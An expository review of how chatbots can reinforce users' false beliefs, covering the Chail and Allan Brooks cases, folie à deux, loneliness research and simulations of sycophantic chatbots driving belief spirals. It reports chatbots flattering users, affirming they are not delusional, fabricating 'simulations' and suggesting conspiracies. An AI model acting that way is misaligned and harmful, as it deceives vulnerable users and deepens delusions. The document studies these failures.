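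A chatbot that writes knowledgeably and kindly makes a good general impression. The check on content has a different weakness, because a chatbot builds its reply partly from the user's messages, so the reply tends to fit what the user already thinks. Sperber and colleagues, writing long before ChatGPT, had no reason to discuss this. When the woman with the leap-year theory reads four paragraphs that start from her own premises, she finds nothing that clashes with those premises.

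Psychologists disagree about how much checking people do by default. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught volunteers supposed Hopi words through sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Volunteers distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggested that people accept a statement first and reject it only with further effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care what a Monishna is. In a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as claims about whether a man is a good father, people did not automatically accept what they read. If Sperber and colleagues are right, chatbot users should be most careful about the claims that matter most to them. But users who believe they have made a discovery or have a special calling care a great deal about it, so inattention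 probably doesn't fully explain their belief.

They also argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments, which would explain why people so easily find support for their own side (confirmation bias). This works well in a group that disagrees but wants the right answer, because each person argues one case and the others look for its flaws. Without dissenters, people become overconfident or move to a more extreme version of what they believed. A chatbot that supplies more arguments for the user's side gives the user more reasons to hold the belief without looking for flaws in it.

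Agreement from others is good evidence only if they reached their view independently and would have objected to a bad idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friend agrees with 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. The friend's agreement triples the odds that an idea is good, and agreement from three such friends, judging separately, multiplies the odds by 27. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with 95% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Ten agreeing replies from the chatbot, even if they were independent, would multiply the odds by about 1.7, less than one friend's agreement does.

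Sperber and colleagues call several of their assumptions speculative. They also suspect that people notice that sources aren't independent only when it is obvious, as when two witnesses have clearly talked to each other. A chatbot's dependence on the user's own words is much harder to notice.

### Delusion as a social failure

Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson (2020), in *Derationalizing Delusions*, argue that research on delusions has focused too much on faulty reasoning. Healthy people can pick up beliefs from one another that are as odd as many delusions. Residents of one community believed a "phantom anaesthetist" was gassing them, and people elsewhere blamed pits in their car windscreens on H-bomb tests that had never taken place. Such episodes can involve thousands of people and usually end within weeks. Small religious groups whose members have intense contact with each other and few outside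 ties can sustain strange beliefs for longer. Members of one such group expected God to appear on a particular cable television channel.

Bell and colleagues think delusions stand out because they usually form outside any community that shares them and don't yield to what other people think, even when holding them loses the person friends. Most delusions also have social themes, such as persecution, a partner's infidelity, a secret admirer or the person's own high rank. Bell and colleagues therefore suspect a fault in "coalitional cognition", the mental processes people use to form alliances, judge status and deal with groups. They think this fault alone might cause some delusions.

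Their proposal is mostly a list of hypotheses to test. They concede that some delusions, such as the belief that parasites are living under one's skin, have no obvious social theme. A blog post written in reply, *Revisiting the Irrationality of Delusions* (2019), found their proposal plausible but objected that the "dominant account" they attack lumps together quite different views. Paranoid participants also played the card game from the previous section differently, even though it involved no judgements about allies or enemies. This is easier to explain by a general fault in learning than by a purely social one.

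Even so, the distinction is useful for assessing chatbot users' beliefs. If ordinary social influence has produced a user's belief, the belief should weaken once the user stops talking to the chatbot and friends start to object. If it survives both, it looks more like a delusion.

### The chatbot as a second witness

People take things to be real partly because others seem to perceive them too. Someone whose friend denied seeing the mug on the table would begin to doubt their own eyes or the friend. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, applies this idea to chatbots. A notebook can store a false belief, but a chatbot also responds to it as a companion would, and its agreement can make a private belief feel shared. According to Osler, the user doesn't have to think the chatbot is a person for this to happen, only to experience it as something like one, a "quasi-Other".

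Osler's argument builds on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the tools or people they rely on. In its best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease keeps addresses in a notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory. Osler uses "distributed delusion" loosely for false beliefs that a user and a chatbot sustain together, including unfounded beliefs well short of illness. The chatbot's replies can sound to the user like independent confirmation, but it usually has only the user's account to go on. Osler notes that when a user asks how to recover a fortune their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, the chatbot offers advice about the mother and Swiss law without asking whether the fortune exists.

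Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas morning 2021, when he was 19, a police officer found him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Chail believed he was a Sith, a *Star Wars* villain, and wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre by British troops at Amritsar. Osler quotes Sarai as calling his plan "very wise" and telling him he was well trained, but these words are not in the sentencing remarks she cites.

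According to the judge's remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so neither the idea nor the weapon came from the chatbot. The judge concluded that Chail became psychotic gradually, from September at the earliest, and was psychotic by Christmas. Osler speculates that Sarai's assent may explain why Chail acted when many people with delusions never do. The dates count against this, since he was already well into his preparations when he joined Replika.

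Sarai may still have strengthened his resolve. Two of the psychiatrists in the case thought so, although they disagreed about his diagnosis. One believed Chail was psychotic, and particularly open to encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. The other did not think he was psychotic, but thought the supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live, however, and Chail told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up.

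Chail did some reality-testing, but with the chatbot. He asked Sarai whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it didn't think so. Five days later he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming. It replied that it was a robot "through and through", and the next day it said their love was real. Hilliard accepted that Chail had tested reality at times but saw force in the argument that he did not accept the results, since he went on believing that he and Sarai would be together after his death. By his own account, Chail had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. His family thought he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, so they could not object to his real plan.

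Osler's account conflicts somewhat with Bell and colleagues' account. If other people's opinions don't change a delusion, a chatbot's opinion shouldn't matter much either. Both accounts could be right if a person who has stopped listening to objections still welcomes agreement, or if agreement matters mainly before a belief is fixed. Chail's case can't settle this, because his beliefs were well advanced by the time he started talking to Sarai.

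### Shared psychosis and the evidence on separation

Psychiatrists knew that delusions could pass between people long before chatbots existed. In 1877 the French physicians Lasègue and Falret described *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), now also called shared psychotic disorder. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* outlines the classic pattern, in which a dominant, more intelligent person with a mental illness passes a fairly plausible delusion to someone who was previously well. The two live closely together, isolated from others, and the second person's delusion fades quickly once they separate.

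Some recorded cases fit this well. Bell and colleagues mention parents who adopted the delusion of their son, who had become psychotic after taking amphetamine. He believed the walls were bugged and that he could pick out the bricks with listening devices by "their different look". But many people who adopt another person's delusion have risk factors for psychosis themselves, often genetic ones, because the two people are usually related. *Folie À Trois* cites reviews in which 90% to 98% of reported cases occurred within the nuclear family. Relatives share genes as well as a home, so it is hard to tell whether the delusion spread from one person to the other or arose from a shared vulnerability.

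The same paper calls social isolation the most consistently identified risk factor, and a 1995 review by Silveira and Seeman found that about two-thirds of those affected were socially isolated. This evidence is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. Isolation was part of the original description, so doctors may be more likely to recognise and publish cases that have it. Also, nobody has counted the isolated households in which one person became deluded and the other did not.

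The evidence on separation has similar problems. It comes largely from a small number of individual case reports. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (2006) searched for all cases reported between 1993 and 2005 and found 64, of which 42 gave enough detail to include. The diagnoses in both partners were more varied than the textbook pattern allows. Doctors generally separate two people by admitting at least one to hospital, where the patient also gets drugs, regular sleep and new company. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, report that most patients need several treatments, including separation. Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026), in *Folie à deux*, wrote that too little is known about the prognosis. Separation probably helps some people who took on a delusion from somebody else, but the case reports can't show how many, or how much of the improvement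 is due to separation alone.

For chatbot users, the equivalent of separation is to stop using the chatbot. That was not enough for Chail, who was in custody or hospital from Christmas Day but still reported Sarai's presence in February. According to Hilliard, she disappeared only after he began antipsychotic medication in March. He is a poor test of the classic pattern, though, because he was already ill when he met Sarai, which makes him the first person in the 1877 description rather than the second.

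### The amplification spiral

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) compare long conversations between a chatbot and a vulnerable user to the old syndrome of folie à deux. The user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next replies. They tested the idea with simulated users, a method that a later section covers.

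Augustin and colleagues offer a more detailed hypothesis, which they call the amplification spiral. It has three parts:

- **Linguistic alignment.** The chatbot picks up the user's wording and sentence structure.
- **Hyperpersonalised generation.** The chatbot produces new content out of the user's own ideas and history.
- **Sycophancy.** The chatbot validates what the user says and does not challenge it.

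The evidence for alignment comes from ordinary conversations. One study that Augustin and colleagues cite compared 16 language models with people completing the same dialogues, and found that the models adapted to their partners' sentence length and use of small grammatical words. Another, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, found that the chatbot adjusted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved gradually towards the chatbot's style. Shared wording normally helps people understand and like each other, so a user might take it as a sign of being understood. Augustin and colleagues say researchers still need to study whether closer alignment makes delusions more likely.

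The examples of personalised content come from press reports. A chatbot reportedly told one man that his mother's anger at him for switching off a shared printer was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". This went further than agreeing with him, because it added his mother to the supposed plot. A friend would probably have tired of the subject or become alarmed, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user does. Another man, aged 47 and with no history of mental illness, reportedly spent more than 300 hours in such conversations.

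Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy matters most of the three. A chatbot could show one without another, for example by copying a user's style while disagreeing with every claim, or by flattering the user without adding anything new. In real conversations, though, they tend to occur together and build up with length, so it will be hard to tell from records of such conversations which one causes the harm. An experiment that varied each separately could better distinguish their effects.

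They accept the comparison with *folie à deux* only as a metaphor. In the classic syndrome, a dominant partner passes on an already formed delusion, whereas here the belief takes shape during the conversation. The chatbot has no beliefs of its own and can't become psychotic. The user and the chatbot also don't share a social world, as a mother and son in the same house do. They think the comparison does capture how far beliefs can drift when nobody challenges them. For users who were previously healthy, they find cults and conspiracy theories a closer parallel than schizophrenia.

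The hypothesis describes a process and doesn't predict who will be affected. Some evidence supports its parts, but nobody has shown that they combine as proposed. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Heavy users who come to no harm seldom appear in case reports, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Loneliness and heavy use

If other people normally hold beliefs in check, people with less company should have more unusual beliefs, and on average they do. In 2018 Michalska da Rocha and colleagues combined 13 studies with 15,647 participants in *Loneliness in Psychosis* and found a moderate correlation of 0.32 between loneliness and psychotic symptoms. Loneliness accounted for about a tenth of the variation in symptoms. The correlation doesn't show which comes first. Lonely people may lack someone to talk them out of a suspicion,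 but suspicious people also avoid others, and friends may withdraw from someone who accuses them of spying.

The largest experiment on chatbots and loneliness is a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but also with less emotional dependence.

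The finding that drew the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so the random assignment supports conclusions about voices and topics, not about heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely. Dohnány and colleagues note that, across this trial and a companion study from the same collaboration, a subset of the most isolated participants accounted for the bad outcomes.

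This pattern could come about in several ways. Isolation could lead to heavy use, since lonely people have more empty evenings and may be readier to see a chatbot as human, a possibility tested in experiments covered in a later section. Heavy use could lead to isolation by taking up time and by making human company seem harder. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer a chatbot that never rejects them, and so lose chances to have their beliefs tested by others. Isolation and heavy use could also make each other worse in the same person. Or something else, such as depression or early psychosis, could keep someone at home and awake with a chatbot.

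To separate these, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use chatbots, for instance by capping use for half of a group of heavy users, and follow everyone for months. They would still learn only about loneliness, which Fang and colleagues also measured, and not about delusions. The evidence for a link between loneliness and delusions in chatbot users still comes from case reports and older research on psychosis.

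Keeping a belief in check takes contact with someone who knows about it and is willing to question it, so loneliness, which is a feeling, may not be the best thing to measure. A lonely person can still have a sister who calls every week and speaks bluntly. Chail lived with his family until days before his arrest, yet the only confidants he named were a chatbot and a horse. Augustin and colleagues advise clinicians to ask patients whether they have told a chatbot about beliefs they have kept from everyone else.

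## When a story told with a chatbot is taken for fact

Chail had created Sarai on an app made for inventing companions, and he still expected to be with her after his death. Many other people talk to characters they have made up without forming such beliefs. Some philosophers think that talking to a chatbot is normally a form of make-believe. If so, some false beliefs could start as stories that the user later takes for fact.

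### Talking to a chatbot as make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1990 that people engage with fiction much as children play pretend. An object he calls a prop guides what the players imagine. In a game of doctors, a cup can be a stethoscope. A novel is also a prop, and readers of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* are supposed to imagine that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy. On this theory, something is fictional if the players of some game are supposed to imagine it.

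A prop doesn't need an author. Walton describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the start of a story about three bears, which people could enjoy even though they knew nobody had written it. People can also be moved by a story they don't believe. A film about snakes can frighten someone who knows there are no snakes in the cinema.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses this theory to explain how people can understand chatbots' replies and learn from them. According to many philosophers, words mean something only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows social conventions or has the right causal connection to the things mentioned. Chatbots seem to fail all these tests. Mallory argues that their replies are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". The text is a prop, like the cracks in the rock, and the user imagines that a character is speaking.

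Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by repeating what people typed and asking how they felt about it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had really believed that the program was a person, she should also have thought herself among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she more probably wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum was there and he was not, but his reasoning gives a useful test of whether someone believes a story or is merely imagining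 it, which is how much it affects what they think and do outside the conversation.

People can still learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory thinks people use pocket calculators in a similar way. They treat the display as an answer to their question, although the calculator understands nothing, and they can trust it because it is reliably correct. A Ouija board also seems to answer questions, but its answers aren't reliable. The theory of make-believe can't settle how far a user should trust a chatbot, because that depends on how its developer built and trained it.

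The user therefore has to work out what to believe and what only to imagine. Someone who asks a voice assistant for the capital of Burkina Faso should believe the answer, Ouagadougou, but only imagine that somebody told them. Films require similar sorting. A viewer of *Fargo* may correctly learn that Fargo is in North Dakota but wrongly conclude that the murders in the film really happened.

Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, grant that this approach offers insights, but argue that it does not resolve critics' concerns that chatbots that imitate empathy will leave users dependent, exploited or deluded. Make-believe doesn't rule out any of these harms. A woman can know that her chatbot companion is a character and still give up her evenings to it, and someone who starts out pretending may later come to believe the fiction.

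Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, and claims only that delusion is neither necessary nor the norm. He argues for this partly by elimination, on the grounds that if users aren't pretending, humanity faces mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale. But some users may be neither pretending nor deluded. Someone asking for a soup recipe may neither imagine a character nor believe in one, and a lonely person may have no settled view of what they are talking to.

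According to the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Tom Roberts, who defends a similar theory, argues that people would have qualms about switching chatbots off or wiping their memory if they took them for real companions, but they have few. Most users probably do have few qualms, but some of those in romantic relationships with chatbots have strong ones.

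### How a novel or a game shows that it is fiction

Novels give readers many reminders that they are fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares novels, video games and chatbots as kinds of fiction. A novel's text is fixed, so readers can't change what happens to the characters. Its chapters and ending give them places to stop, reflect and shake off its mood. Games let players act, but mostly within set rules, and loading screens and levels separate the game from the rest of the day.

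Live-action role-players, who act out a story in person, have safe words for stopping the game and meet afterwards to talk it over. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) explains that these customs protect players against "bleed", in which a character's feelings carry over into the player's own life. Players need this protection even though they know they are playing.

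Chatbots lack most of these signals. Their messages look like messages from a friend, they are available at any hour, and the conversation has no set ending. The story can also include the user's job, family and the day's news. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and presume, based on commercial incentives, that companies design it that way for profit. Users also can't discuss the story with other readers, as they could with a novel, because nobody else has read the conversation.

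One remedy is to tell users that what the chatbot says is fiction, as the role-play service Character.AI does with a notice where they type: "everything Characters say is made up". A general-purpose chatbot can't carry that notice, because its users also want correct recipes and tax rules from it.

A conversation can also turn into fiction without anyone announcing it. When the journalist Kevin Roose talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, he asked who had trained it. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples. He asked for their surnames and got them, along with a short story about each person. When he asked whether these were their real names, the chatbot replied that its trainers were hiding their identities from it. Roine and colleagues point out that each question gave the program something to build on, including his suspicion that the names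 were false. Much later, after the chatbot had declared its love, Roose asked for help buying a rake, and it went back to plain, informative prose.

### Users who know they are pretending

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of them recruited through a Chinese social media platform. Many described deliberately suspending disbelief. One woman knew that her partner was "just a server sitting somewhere" but still felt butterflies when he asked about her day. Another opened the app only late at night, alone and with the lights off, to keep the outside world out. Pang and colleagues call this protected space a "magic circle", a term from the study of games.

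The illusion often broke. Filters blocked romantic messages halfway through a conversation, and chatbots forgot names or events that the couple had "experienced" together. After an update changed her companion's tone, one user felt that "my lover had been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face". Participants often repaired the illusion by explaining the fault within the story. One said that her partner was having a bad day. Another decided that hers had amnesia after a car crash they had role-played. She was explaining away evidence, as deluded people do, but she knew it, and told the interviewers that she did it to avoid admitting that the program's memory had reset.

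The boundary was less clear for others. Asked to describe their relationship, 12 participants called it virtual, six called it both virtual and real, eight said it had gone from virtual to real, and four called it real. Those who called it virtual had been involved with AI companions for a median of about four months, compared with more than 16 months for those who said it had become real. Long use may blur the boundary, or people who see the relationship as a game may get bored and leave. Interviews at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

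Calling a relationship real is also different from believing that the chatbot is a person. One of the four participants who called theirs real said her partner existed in a world they had built together out of language, but she also described language models as mirrors of their users and complained about their limited memory. Some participants acted as if the chatbot could suffer. One stopped giving hers instructions because it felt like bullying, and several said losing their companion would be a bereavement. By Mallory's test, these responses look more like belief than the secretary's behavior as he describes it, although people also grieve for characters in long-running television series.

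The second study concerns shorter and wilder stories. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed user-written descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and 1,000 chosen at random, along with 2,078 Reddit posts by users. Of the popular characters, 63% were written as having an intimate relationship with the user, 22% involved violence and 8% belonged to the mafia or another crime group.

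In many of the posts, users criticized the story as a co-author might. One user wanted a character to fall in love slowly and was annoyed when it proposed after a single compliment. Others complained that unwanted sexual content, or a filter that cut off a reply, broke their immersion. Several posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more of use in a day, and some called themselves addicted. So people can be deeply immersed, and even harmed, while still treating the story as fiction.

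Neither study measured belief, and Kieserman and colleagues did not see any conversations. People who had lost touch with reality might also be less likely to volunteer for a long interview or discuss plotting on Reddit. Still, the studies cast doubt on the idea that immersion alone is enough to produce false beliefs. The users in these studies had chosen a character and a plot, whereas Allan Brooks had asked about mathematics.

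### Allan Brooks and the mathematics of time

Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, appears to be the man with the formula from the first section. The *New York Times* reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). In May 2025 he talked to ChatGPT for nearly 300 hours over almost three weeks, about 14 hours a day. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025).

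It started when Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and the conversation moved on to his own ideas about numbers and time. ChatGPT treated these as a new mathematical framework, which Brooks named "chronoarithmics" with its help, according to the technology site Futurism.

Brooks had used ChatGPT for years as a better search engine, but he was now coming to treat it as a lab partner and companion. Hill and Freedman report that on the fifth day he named it Lawrence, after the British butler his friends had long joked he would have when he struck it rich. The chatbot told him that chronoarithmics could have valuable uses. This interested him because he had once run his own business and had to dissolve it during his divorce.

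Roine and colleagues analyse the published excerpts as a story in which Brooks is the hero on a lonely quest and Lawrence is his loyal assistant with superhuman skills. They argue that whenever Brooks wanted a reality check, the chatbot introduced a new "masterplot", a familiar story template with parts for both of them.

| What Brooks doubted | What ChatGPT replied | The story it resembles |
|---|---|---|
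| Whether someone who had not finished high school could make such a discovery | It listed figures such as Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci, and said that formal education "often teaches people what to think, not how to think" | The lone inventor |
| Whether the framework worked in the real world | It ran what it called simulations of breaking standard encryption, and urged him to warn people | The techno-thriller |
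| Why the government agencies and security companies he had contacted did not react | It said that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable" | The conspiracy |

According to Futurism, he also asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, and once asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

Brooks contacted the agencies to check his theory, and their silence was evidence against it. Because of the conspiracy story, he took the silence as evidence that the theory was right. The woman who invented amnesia for her companion did something similar, but she knew she was protecting a fiction, while Brooks believed the conspiracy was the real reason nobody had answered.

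Roine and colleagues give several reasons why Brooks found all this credible. The replies looked like factual writing, with confident language and rigorous-looking numbered lists. He also knew of machines that could do such things from fiction, and compared Lawrence to J.A.R.V.I.S., the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films. Playing the lonely hero set him apart from everyone except his helper. Finally, a traditional hero comes home and looks back on what happened, but Brooks's story never ended, and each plot gave way to the next before he could step back and judge it.

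Roine and colleagues also draw on the literary theorist Richard Walsh, who defines fictionality by how people take a statement. When people hear a joke or read a novel, its literal truth is not the point. In Brooks's case, they argue, the two roles created a setting in which whatever Lawrence said seemed credible. Walsh's definition fits the chatbot's side of the conversation better than Brooks's, because Brooks cared enough about literal truth to ask for an honest opinion more than 50 times. By Mallory's test he believed the story, because he acted on it outside the chat.

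A simpler explanation is that Brooks asked reasonable questions of a source he had trusted for years and got sycophantic answers and false output, including the simulations. The story templates then explain the form of those answers. Roine and colleagues believe the templates serve to keep users engaged, but a transcript can't show why a program produces a plot. A program that continues the text so far, as Shanahan and colleagues describe, could produce the same plots without any such purpose. Roine and colleagues also caution that Brooks, now an advocate for responsible chatbot use, has probably selected excerpts that support his views. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has since studied the complete chats, according to Fortune.

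Brooks stopped believing the story after consulting Google's Gemini, which he used for work. Gemini replied that he had seen a demonstration of how language models can generate convincing but false narratives. When he then confronted Lawrence, it conceded that "a lot of what we built was simulated" and added that it was proud of how things had ended. This reply still gave him a role in a story, as the man who escaped. Fortune reports that he felt shaken and betrayed, and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

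Gemini may have answered differently because it didn't have three weeks of shared story behind its reply. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of the chatbot Claude at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have become absurd and correcting course, according to Longreads (2025). His belief had damaged his health, work and family life, but he gave it up when a source he trusted contradicted it, whereas a delusion in the strict sense should have persisted.

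### How users lose the fictional frame

Sometimes nobody sets up a fictional frame. In the published accounts of Brooks's case, he asks for explanations and honest opinions, never for a story. Asked about the case, OpenAI told Hill and Freedman that it was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right", but Brooks was not role-playing. A later section looks at models that continue a persona because they treat a sincere user as someone role-playing.

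A user might also ask for a story and later forget having asked. The woman from the first section, who wanted a paragraph about a drowned queen, could wonder weeks later whether the queen was trying to reach her. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because people do forget where their ideas came from, and some of the companion users said that a virtual relationship had become real. However, those users still knew that they were talking to a program, and neither they nor Brooks had forgotten asking for a story. To document such a case, researchers would need the full chat record, including the original request, and evidence of what the user believed later.

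Finally, the chatbot can deny that anything is wrong when the user asks. Records show that Brooks repeatedly questioned ChatGPT and was reassured, and that Sarai told Chail he was not delusional. These denials may have kept the beliefs alive, but that is unproven. Brooks gave up his theory after a different chatbot told him the truth, which suggests that an honest answer from ChatGPT might have stopped him sooner. But Chail went on believing in Sarai even though it told him it was a robot, which suggests that an honest answer is not always enough.

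## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

We can't tell from Allan Brooks's case whether ChatGPT's agreement alone was enough to convince him, because he also spent most of each day in the chat and had reasons to want the discovery to be real. A mathematical model can leave out those other influences. Researchers write rules for a simulated user and a simulated chatbot, run the conversation thousands of times, and change one rule at a time. The results apply to people only to the extent that they resemble the simulated user.

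### One question and a hundred rounds

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who wants to settle a single yes-or-no question, H. In their example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. The truth is always H = 1, but the user starts out 50% sure of each. Every round has four steps:

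1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts, comparable to the day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, which means that it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes one up if necessary.
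4. The user revises her belief.

The number π is the sycophancy rate. Fanous and colleagues measured it at 50% to 70% for leading models, figures that Chandra and colleagues cite as a rough guide to real chatbots.

In the first version the user is naive, meaning that she takes every report to be impartial. She revises her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

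new odds of danger = old odds × P(report | dangerous) ÷ P(report | safe)

If vaccines were dangerous, a report would point to danger with probability 3/5, and if they were safe, with probability 2/5. Each report of danger therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She starts at even odds, so after *n* more reports of danger than of safety, her odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1. Eleven more reports of danger than of safety bring her to about 86 to 1, and a twelfth brings her to about 130 to 1, past the 99 to 1 needed to be 99% sure.

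Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds. They chose 99% to represent the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user said last, without trying to persuade her of anything. Her belief spirals because it affects what she says next. One validated doubt moves her belief from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the same doubt in the next round. A second moves it to 69% and a third to 77%.

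### What happened to the naive user

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates (π). With an impartial chatbot, the naive user hardly ever spiralled; the model's rules imply a rate of about 0.8%, due to unlucky runs of misleading facts. The spiralling rate was significantly higher at every level of sycophancy they tested, even π = 0.1, and reached 50% at π = 1.

At π = 1 the replies contain no information about vaccines, so half the users become sure of the truth and half become sure of the falsehood. The outcome depends on the opinion the user voices first, as Chandra and colleagues say, but only partly, because she can voice the other opinion later. Calculating from the model's rules gives about a 74% chance that she ends up on the side she started with. The same calculation gives a spiral rate of roughly 36% for π = 0.6, the middle of the range that Fanous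 and colleagues measured.

To separate the effect of false evidence from that of sycophancy, the researchers simulated another chatbot that made things up equally often but at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. At π = 1, the rules imply spirals in about 23% of cases, compared with 50% for the sycophantic version. Random errors cause fewer spirals because they partly cancel out instead of continuing to push the user in the direction they are already going.

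### How true statements can mislead

Developers can reduce false output by having a chatbot look up sources and cite them. Chandra and colleagues model this with a chatbot that can report only true facts but chooses the one that best suits the user. The naive user spiralled less often than before, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1.

This is because the chatbot has two facts to choose from. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing to danger, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A fully sycophantic chatbot therefore gives a user who says that vaccines are dangerous a true and alarming report 64% of the time. She assumes that these reports are a fair sample of the facts. If they were, she would be right to conclude that vaccines are dangerous.

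If she says instead that vaccines are safe, she gets an alarming report only when both facts are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. Averaged over what she might say, the replies move her towards the truth while she is less than about 71% sure of the falsehood, and away from it once she is surer. Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones make her 77% sure, so a short run of bad luck early on can be enough to take her past that threshold. For π = 1, the spiral rate is roughly 15%.

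A real chatbot has far more than two facts to choose from. Someone who asks it about vaccine injuries every evening could read about a different genuine case each time for years.

### The user who has been warned

In the next version of the model, the user has been warned about sycophancy. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often her chatbot picks them that way. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she revises her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. On average, she learns roughly how sycophantic her chatbot is. If it is very sycophantic, her belief about vaccines mostly stays near 50%, because she has no reliable source.

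The warning greatly reduced spiralling. No more than about 1.5% of warned users spiralled at any sycophancy rate. PPC Land, an advertising trade news site, points out that the chart for warned users has an axis that ends at 0.015, while the axis for naive users runs to 0.6.

| User | Chatbot | Rate of catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Can invent evidence | Rises with π, up to 0.5 |
| Naive | True facts only | Lower, but still rises with π |
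| Warned | Can invent evidence | At most about 0.015; above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines |
| Warned | True facts only | At most about 0.015; rises with π and is above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

When the chatbot could invent evidence, moderate sycophancy fooled the warned user most. Suppose for simplicity that she already knows π. If it is 0.5 and the chatbot agrees with her that vaccines are dangerous, she should multiply her odds not by 1.5 but by

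(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14

It would take 35 net agreeing replies of this kind to make her 99% sure, which can happen in a long conversation. If π is 0.8, each agreeing reply has a weight of only 1.05, and even 100 in a row would not make her that sure. She can also detect a very sycophantic chatbot, because it agrees with her even after she changes sides. A moderately sycophantic one disagrees often enough to seem independent, and she still learns something from it, so she keeps listening. A disagreeing reply always has its full weight of 1.5, because only the impartial strategy produces one in this version of the model.

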